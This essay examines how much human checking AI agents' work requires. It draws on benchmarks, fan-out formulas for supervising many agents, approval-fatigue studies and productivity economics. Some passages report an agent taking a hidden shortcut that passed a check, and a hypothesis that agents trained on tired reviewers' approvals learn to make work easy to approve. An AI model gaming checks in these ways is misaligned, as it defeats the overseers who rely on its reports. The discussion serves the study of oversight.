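Tests at least leave people with less to check, but some of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 have no adequate test. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

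The evaluation designs are improving, however. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are only a few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. This progress may increase checking time at first, because an experienced researcher can reject a hopeless design quickly but has to read a borderline one closely.

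A common proposal for reducing the time people spend checking is to have a second model review the first one's work. The result on philosophical arguments is relevant because scoring an argument is a form of checking. If models are worse than people at scoring arguments, a model reviewer will be least dependable on the work that takes people longest to check.

People also disagree about such work. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which experienced researchers had chosen the better of each pair. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimates that researchers agree with the recorded choices only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A company that wants a more dependable verdict on a research plan may therefore have to pay several reviewers.

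A manager can't safely assume that an agent will do a task well just because the task is easy to check. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. But *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties and found that simple, measurable properties poorly described where agents excel.

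### TasteVal and the improvement in research judgment

The best evidence that models' judgment is improving quickly comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. To separate this skill from programming, the test used two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, described each experiment in words, and the Coder wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in results came from the Researcher's choices.

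The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and last up to 120 hours in total. The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits on computing and time. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

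Each of the 20 models received a multiplier for how efficiently it used computing time. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

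Progress has been slower on another of Jaffe and Sherburn's measures, the quality of the final result regardless of how much computing a model used. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

TasteVal's tasks are also designed to be easy to verify. A computer typically scores a submission in less than ten minutes, however much work went into it, so *a* is close to 0. To see how much this helped the models, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher did not know how its work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the scoring function, so the lower multipliers probably understate how the models would compare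 with people under the same conditions.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training is partly random. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. If it reports a chance improvement as a discovery, the person checking the work may have to rerun the experiment, which can take as long as the original run.

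Another test in the study is close to checking a research design. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. If the predictions were accurate enough, people could use them to reject bad plans before running them. The models' accuracy is now halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than the growth in the multiplier, so plans may improve faster than the ability to judge them in advance.

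TasteVal is strong evidence that models can direct experiments well when they get quick, clear feedback. It is weaker evidence about the judgment tasks in METR's update, since it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new methods among the 540 model submissions they classified, but the human experts produced none either.

### Checking rewritten research software

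Scientific software can run without errors and still give wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes an August 2026 field report in which OpenAI and academic partners reviewed eight projects, mostly in biology. Researchers had used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite ageing programs. People set the goals and decided how to test the results, while agents wrote most of the code. Much of the human effort moved from programming to verification.

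In some of the projects, the old program still worked, so the team could check the new one against it. One team rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where short sequences of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 sequences from yeast, and the two versions agreed on 99.815% of single sequences and 99.883% of paired ones. The work of such a comparison depends little on how many lines the agent wrote, so *a* is low. But someone still has to decide whether the disagreements, about 19 in every 10,000 single sequences, matter.

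For bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics, agreement with the old program was not enough to show that the new version was correct. The new version ran two to 20 times faster, but at first two of its more advanced methods had faults that a reader of the output could easily miss. In one method, the agent had used the reciprocal of a control parameter, and the calculation had another fault that earlier comparisons had not revealed.

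The researchers found that fault with a calibration test. They generated thousands of artificial datasets from known values and used the program to estimate those values. Each time, they recorded where the true value ranked among the program's estimates. A correct method puts the true value at every rank about equally often. The faulty one produced a lopsided distribution, which evened out after the repair. The computer ran the repetitive steps, but a person had to know this kind of test existed and suspect that the program needed it.

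Philip Ewels, who led a project to combine 15 quality-control tools in one program, called agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". He built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work. The new program cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes, so the extra checking may well have been worth it.

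HI.SIM, a library for simulating genetic data, needed less oversight. Agents cut its running time by about 31% without changing its output. This is close to the earlier *a* = 0 example, where the only things to check are that the program is faster and that it still gives the same answers. The field report relies on participants' accounts of completed projects and states that its findings don't come from a representative study. It shows how effort shifted in these cases, but not how often verification takes more time than agents save.

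### Finding out what was intended and what is missing

A checker needs to know what the work was supposed to achieve, and the written instructions rarely contain all of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* examined this problem in coding benchmarks built from real open-source changes. The original contributors had often settled the details in long discussions, so the issue description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. Some tests are too strict because they were written for one particular solution. When an agent's code fails such a test, a person has to work out whether the code is wrong or just solves the problem differently.

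Carefully screening the tests can make these false alarms rare. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the benchmark's issues, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Few companies will have screened their own tests this thoroughly.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in TasteVal, the models also had to guess at intentions. In almost every attempt, the models built their own test data. Opus 5.0 often picked public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden ones. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. An engineer who sees a good result on an agent's own tests therefore has to check whether those tests measured the right thing.

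In longer tasks, the agent makes more choices that the instructions don't cover. Suppose the online shop's agent makes two of these an hour, such as how to round a discount or what to do with an unpaid invoice. A two-hour change then contains four of them, and a 16-hour change contains 32. If the engineer has to reconstruct the reason for each, this part of checking has an exponent of about 1, or more if the choices affect one another.

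Omissions are even harder to find, because a reviewer who reads the changed code sees only what the agent did. Suppose the shop also sends a monthly sales report to the tax authority, using a separate program that still reads prices as decimals. The agent never opens that program, so its changes contain no sign of the problem, and every existing test passes. To notice it, the engineer has to remember that the report exists or search the shop's systems for everything that uses prices. The search could take as long after a two-hour change as after a 16-hour one, because it depends on the size of the systems, not the amount of new code. That keeps *a* low for this part of checking, but makes even short tasks slow to check properly.

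The engineer could ask the agent to list its assumptions and everything it left unchanged. This would probably help with choices the agent knew it was making. The list would be less useful for the tax report, because an agent that didn't know about the report could not list it.

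## How many agents can one person supervise well?

When an agent can work longer between checks, its supervisor has time to supervise other agents. In the early 2000s, researchers who studied people controlling teams of robots worked out a formula for how many robots one person can manage.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. The fan-out is

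FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 25 minutes before it needs attention, and an engineer then takes five minutes to review the work and decide what comes next. During those 25 minutes the engineer can attend to five other agents, so the fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6.

Neglect time describes how much oversight a task needs, which may differ from how much it gets. The engineer could start 12 of these agents, but at five minutes each, the engineer would reach each agent only once an hour. Every agent would then spend half of each hour idle or working below standard.

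Even six is optimistic. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and false alarms don't matter. In practice, several agents may need attention at once. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), then according to queueing theory each of the six agents waits an average of about seven minutes per round, even though the engineer is idle about a fifth of the time. Long waits are common at Anthropic, according to Fortin's *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (2026).

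### What people managed with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in a competition with cash prizes. Eight people directed 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a better kind bounced off obstacles, and the best planned paths around nearby ones. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones. Interaction time, which Olsen and Wood calculated from their other measurements, did not differ significantly between the three kinds. People managed more of the better robots because they could leave them alone for longer, as an optimist about time horizons would expect.

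However, interaction time increases with the number of machines. It includes choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer with more robots. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, interaction time was 39% higher with 4.4 robots moving than with 1.6. The increase is probably larger for AI agents, because a person can see at a glance where a robot is in a maze but has to read to find out what an agent has done.

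Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by putting a robot in a random place and timing it until it stopped making progress. This method consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. People usefully redirected robots heading for a dead end, but they also set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems. Some robots may therefore have received more oversight than they needed. METR also tests agents without supervision, so its horizons may, for the same reasons, overestimate how long people will leave agents alone.

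### Faster agents need attention sooner

Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do two hours' worth of human work between checks with a 95% chance of success. The faster the agent works, the sooner it needs the next check. The table shows how many such agents one engineer can supervise if each check takes ten minutes.

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Running time between checks | Fan-out | Work covered per hour of the engineer's attention |
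|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 2 hours | 13 | 12 hours |
| 5 times as fast | 24 minutes | 3.4 | 12 hours |
| 20 times as fast | 6 minutes | 1.6 | 12 hours |

The same effect occurs with robots. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the number of robots that people kept moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6.

The last column of the table stays the same because each ten-minute check still covers two hours of work. The number of agents someone runs is therefore a poor guide to how much work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that designers can raise a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. An engineer with 13 slow agents may get no more done than a colleague with three or four fast ones.

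Ten minutes may also be too short for checking two hours of work. The lawyer who checks contract summaries spends 15 minutes per hour of work, so she would need 30. An agent working at five times human speed would finish the two hours of work in 24 minutes, which makes the fan-out 24/30 + 1 = 1.8. A longer horizon wouldn't raise it, because doubling the amount of work between checks would double both the neglect time and the interaction time.

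Some engineers try to get around these limits by putting an agent in charge of other agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a manager agent that delegates work, keeps checking the results and passes on only the decisions that a person must make. Osmani suggests that people with such setups may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. A person could then give each agent much less attention. But the agents may still need that attention if the manager agent checks their work poorly, because no person will see the faults it misses.

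### Rare failures and divided attention

The fan-out formula assumes that people pay full attention each time they check. Suppose the engineer with six agents checks each one twice an hour, for a total of 96 checks in an eight-hour day. If 5% of the work periods between checks contain a serious fault, the engineer finds about five faults a day and has good reason to stay alert. If the agents improve and the rate drops to 0.5%, a fault turns up about once every two days.

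The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Operators of an automated plant mostly watch, and research on vigilance had already found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose the skill of running the plant by hand because they rarely do it, yet they must take over when the automation fails, which is when the job is hardest.

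Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in 2010, using the term complacency for monitoring a machine less closely than the situation requires. People were complacent mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and more so when the automation had been consistently reliable. An engineer who supervises several reliable agents faces both conditions. Experts were complacent as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate the problem. However, the experiments mostly used simulated cockpits and control panels. A pilot may have only seconds to notice a faulty gauge, while a coding agent's work stays on the screen until someone reads it.

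### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents, because using today's agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. One cause is approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop checking them closely. People also practise less of the work themselves, so they get worse at judging it, and beginners may never learn how.

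The paper draws on other researchers' studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its most relevant evidence is a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues also warn, though they have not observed this, that if companies train agents on the approvals of tired supervisors, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve without close review.

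Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give some support to the idea of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) describes stronger evidence from a later Anthropic trial, in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did.

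### What it takes to audit an agent properly

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, adds fieldwork from a computational biology laboratory. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent.) Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they checked the agent's steps.

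Passi and Singh also describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and reading their 7,230-word log would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of birthplaces could check the answer much faster. A supervisor who only has to check the result can therefore manage more agents than one who must also check the method.

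These cases are evidence of how long a proper audit can take, but not of how well people sustain attention, because the laboratory team examined finished runs instead of watching agents continuously. Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, and that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight with users. The fieldwork doesn't test either claim.

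Even an expert supervising only one agent may leave more to it than they realise. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts used an AI coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect on what the analysts recommended.

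Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and using it may have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The analysts without AI were not chosen at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. Even if the agent improved the work, a company that relies on an expert's independent judgment may be getting much less of it than it thinks.

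### How fast do supervisors lose their skills?

*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts the loss of skill into a formula. Suppose people handle a share *h* of cases without relying on the AI's answer, and learn from those cases in which the AI fails. On the remaining cases, they lose skill. Their skill holds steady or grows only if

h ≥ γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast they lose skill when they rely on it. If γ is a tenth of φ, people must handle half the cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 91% when it fails 1% of the time. In the paper's example, a 1% failure rate would mean radiologists have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, so a hospital would save little of their time.

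This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that a more reliable AI still raises the required share as long as checking a correct answer teaches people less than dealing with a failure does. But if checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the required share in the example rises only from about 15% to 17%. Estimating the size of the problem therefore requires measuring how much supervisors learn from routine checks.

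### Paying people to stay vigilant

Even a skilled and rested supervisor needs a reason to check carefully. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a person who puts in effort *e* catches the error with probability *q*(*e*). The final result is therefore wrong with probability

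p × (1 − q(e))

If pay depends only on whether the final result is correct, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $10 and catches 90% of errors, while a reviewer who skips it catches none. The employer pays a bonus *B* for each correct result. If the AI makes errors on a fraction *p* of tasks, checking raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus by 0.9*p*, so it is worth the effort only if 0.9 × *p* × *B* is at least $10. When the error rate is 10%, the bonus must be at least $111. At 1%, it must be at least $1,111, and the employer has to pay it on almost every task because almost every result is correct.

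This example assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't recover the bonus through fines or lower salaries. Many reviewers also care about their reputation or the people an error would hurt, so a smaller bonus would be enough to get them to check. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone don't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, and employers may respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

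But rarer errors also reduce the need to check. If an uncaught error costs the company $500, the $10 check pays for itself only when the AI fails on more than about 2.2% of tasks. Below that rate, a reviewer who skips the check saves the company money. If an uncaught error costs $100,000, the check is worth making even when the AI fails only once in 9,000 tasks. The incentive problem is therefore most serious where errors are rare but very costly.

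*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* also finds that employers can avoid the problem by changing how they pay reviewers. One way would be to plant known errors in some tasks and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of about $222 per catch is enough to make checking worthwhile, however reliable the AI becomes. That costs the employer an average of $10 per task. Someone would also have to invent errors that reviewers can't tell from real ones, which is meta-work.

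Experiments also suggest that incentives matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to poor incentives rather than a fixed human weakness. Better incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people had a higher mental load and completed fewer tasks. Similarly, in Olsen and Wood's work with robots, some students paid just for taking part made little effort, and fan-out was much higher once there were prizes to win. A well-motivated supervisor may check more carefully but have time for fewer agents.

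### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

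Anthropic argues that this is a different way of supervising, not neglect, because good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. The argument is reasonable. If an agent asks for approval 60 times in an hour and each request takes ten seconds to review, the engineer spends ten minutes on small decisions that keep interrupting other work. Spending those ten minutes reviewing the finished changes would make it easier to see how they fit together. Mitchell and colleagues, though critical of current practice, also recommend reviewing related actions in batches.

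The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but it doesn't show whether they monitor it closely enough, because it doesn't measure how often they should have interrupted. If the agent went badly wrong in 10% of turns, interrupting 9% could mean that users caught nearly every serious error, but if it went badly wrong in 30%, they missed most of them. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway, and that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

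Some of the oversight that Claude Code receives may be unnecessary. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 45 minutes in January 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic cautions that running time and human time are not directly comparable, but concludes that agents could handle more independence than people give them. Its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

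Stepping in later doesn't help if the agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a company asked people to approve only these, they would get about one request for every 125 actions. Claude classified the actions for Anthropic, often without access to the rest of the task, so a company would need to draw up its own list of irreversible actions.

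Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in agents' work as a test of attention. A team can use this test to find out how many agents its engineers can supervise well. If an engineer catches nine in ten planted errors with three agents but only six in ten with eight, then eight is too many, even if the fan-out formula gives a limit of eight or more.

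## What does the history of slow productivity gains suggest?

Writing tests, building monitors and finding out how many agents an engineer can supervise all take time before they save any. Companies that adopted earlier technologies also had to reorganise before they gained much. Their experience can help show whether today's oversight work is mostly setup or will last as long as people use agents.

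### Computers and electric motors

In 1987, about two decades after companies began buying computers in large numbers, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had slowed as computers spread, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox.

Three years later, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Owners had to place the machines where the belts could reach them. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so people worked much as before.

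The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through the factory. But they had to redesign the factory first. Rinehart (2026), retelling David's account in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, dates the wider change to after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first power stations opened.

Both technologies eventually raised productivity, which is partly why economists cite them. But technologies that never raise productivity also start with weak results. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that poor early performance means gains are coming. Using this history as evidence about AI agents requires knowing what caused the delay and whether the same cause is at work now.

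### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, proposed a cause for slow productivity gains. To benefit from a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, companies must also make intangible investments, like new procedures and training. Accountants rarely count the results as assets. While a company is making these investments, it seems to produce less with the same staff. When they pay off, its productivity seems to grow more than it really does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

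Suppose a software company has ten engineers who each finish ten features a year. It buys AI agents, and in the first year three engineers switch from writing features to building tests and working out which tasks the agents can handle. The agents help the other seven finish 11 features each. In later years, fewer engineers work on these procedures and the rest finish more features. The last column of the table counts the new procedures as output, valued at the number of features their builders would otherwise have finished.

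| Year | Engineers building procedures | Features per remaining engineer | Features finished | Output including procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 77 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 96 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 126 | 140 |

Measured by features alone, productivity falls by 23% in the first year, then rises by 25% and 31%. With the procedures included, output rises by 10%, 9% and 17%. The example assumes that the procedures are worth the effort put into them. If they are useless, the 23% fall is a real loss.

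Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Economists usually calculate total factor productivity (TFP) growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that growth in labour and capital explains. Hidden investment distorts this calculation in two ways. It is output that nobody counts, so measured growth is too low while the investment is increasing. It also adds to a stock of hidden capital that nobody counts as an input, so measured growth is too high when that stock starts to yield results. For one kind of technology, the two effects combine to give

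true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here *s* is visible investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the value of everything a company builds per dollar of visible investment, so *m* − 1 is the hidden part. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock.

Suppose companies spend 2% of output on a new technology, and each visible dollar comes with $9 of hidden investment. If investment grows by 10% a year and the accumulated stock grows by 5%, the gap is 5 percentage points, so measured productivity growth is 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points, too low. If investment growth later slows to 3% while the stock grows by 6%, measured growth is about 0.5 points too high. When both grow at the same rate, the error is zero, even though companies still make hidden investments every year. So a rise in measured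 productivity growth would not show that companies had stopped spending time on procedures.

### Estimates for computers and software

To estimate *m*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values. If investors value a company at far more than its visible assets, the difference may reflect assets that its accounts leave out. Brynjolfsson and two other economists had earlier found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The 2018 draft used $10. On that assumption, counting hidden investment linked to software put TFP 18.2% above its measured level at the start of 2017, and counting hidden investment linked to hardware put it 4.4% above. In the version Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson published in 2021, the two together put TFP 15.9% above official measures by the end of 2017.

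But the hidden investment didn't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the draft, measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. After correcting for hidden investment, it fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a drop of 1.68 points. Companies had also been making large hidden investments before the slowdown, so the correction raised growth more in the earlier period than in the later one.

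The method also depends on investors pricing companies correctly. This is a particular problem for AI, because any excess optimism about AI companies will look like hidden capital. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

### What happened at factories that adopted AI

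The J-curve in national statistics is mostly a measurement error, since companies are better off than they appear. But McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that early losses from AI can be real. They surveyed factories with the US Census Bureau in 2021 about their use of AI for tasks such as inspecting products, scheduling production and forecasting sales, and linked the answers to production records. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The data predate generative AI, so the study provides evidence about how companies adjust to a new technology but not about supervising agents.

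One study compared factories with similar equipment, management and staff, and found that those using more AI were less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 showed a loss of about 2%. A third method estimated a loss of 44%, but only for factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These made up about 3% of the sample and mostly had less digital data. The third method also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, which the researchers could test in part but not prove. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of the typical adopter's loss.

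The factories' other records suggest that disruption caused the losses. Factories that used more AI had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer workers.

Later results were better. Among firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021, those that used it more had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. But these figures exclude any firms that closed because AI harmed them. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip usually lasts.

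Younger firms did better than older ones. Firms that pursued growth through new products and markets also had smaller early losses, while those that competed on low costs did not. Among factories, the dip was smaller in those that ran continuously with few product changes, which gives an AI system more consistent data to learn from.

The losses were concentrated in factories at least 25 years old. Many of these factories dropped established management practices when they adopted AI, and the researchers estimate that this explains about half of their productivity loss. Ordinary workers there became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets. Such practices help workers notice problems. A software company that stops reviewing code when it adopts agents could also become worse at noticing problems, and any resulting losses would come from too little oversight.

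### AI and the US economy so far

If AI is in the early part of a J-curve, companies should be spending heavily before national figures show much gain. Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, puts the visible part of this spending, on data centres and their equipment, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the figure to about 0.6%.

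These estimates cover the demand that the spending creates, not any improvement in how people work. Furman believes that AI is beginning to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation. In July, Furman gave the Chinese business news outlet Yicai a rough figure for AI's contribution (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). US labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that total.

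Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

Others think the gains have already arrived. In February 2026, Ma reported Brynjolfsson's argument that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy began to enter the J-curve's "harvest phase" (*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The following month, Alex Imas also saw signs of AI in the national figures, after a large upward revision (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

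Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees. He told Yicai that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment, which would not be evidence of a harvest. He calculates that labour productivity growth then slowed in 2026 and that TFP fell. National figures for a year or two are noisy and often revised, so neither reading is secure, but the estimates from the second half of 2026 give little support for a large gain.

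### Other explanations for the weak signal

Hidden investment is only one possible reason why measured productivity gains are weak. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in US banks, cites four explanations Brynjolfsson gave for the computer paradox in 1993. Statisticians might be measuring output and inputs badly, companies might need time to learn, some companies might be gaining only at others' expense, or managers might be using the technology poorly. The current debate about AI mostly concerns mismeasurement, slow adoption and the possibility that the gains are small.

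Apart from the J-curve, official figures may also mismeasure productivity by missing improvements in quality or the value of free digital services. Syverson examined these errors in 2017 and found them too small to explain the slowdown after 2004. They may be larger for AI, but that claim would need evidence.

The evidence for slow adoption is stronger. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describe adoption as widespread but shallow. Furman told Yicai that firms fall into three groups. Most have not used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. The rest have hired people to explore it but do not yet produce more, so their productivity has fallen. If a tenth of the economy became 20% more productive and another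 tenth became 10% less productive, the overall gain would be only 1%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that the gains may just be small. He concluded in 2024 that, given the tasks AI models were meant to perform, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). The reasoning is roughly that the overall gain equals the share of work AI affects multiplied by the saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of all work and saves 15% of its cost, the economy gains 0.75%.

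Acemoglu's argument predates agents that can do a day's work, and the share of work AI could affect is surely larger now. But how much an agent saves depends partly on how much oversight it needs. An agent that takes over a ten-hour task but needs four hours of oversight saves at most six hours, before counting the cost of running it. Heavy oversight could therefore be one reason for small productivity gains. As long as most firms barely use AI, though, national figures can't show how much oversight it needs at the firms that use it more.

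### Which oversight work is an investment?

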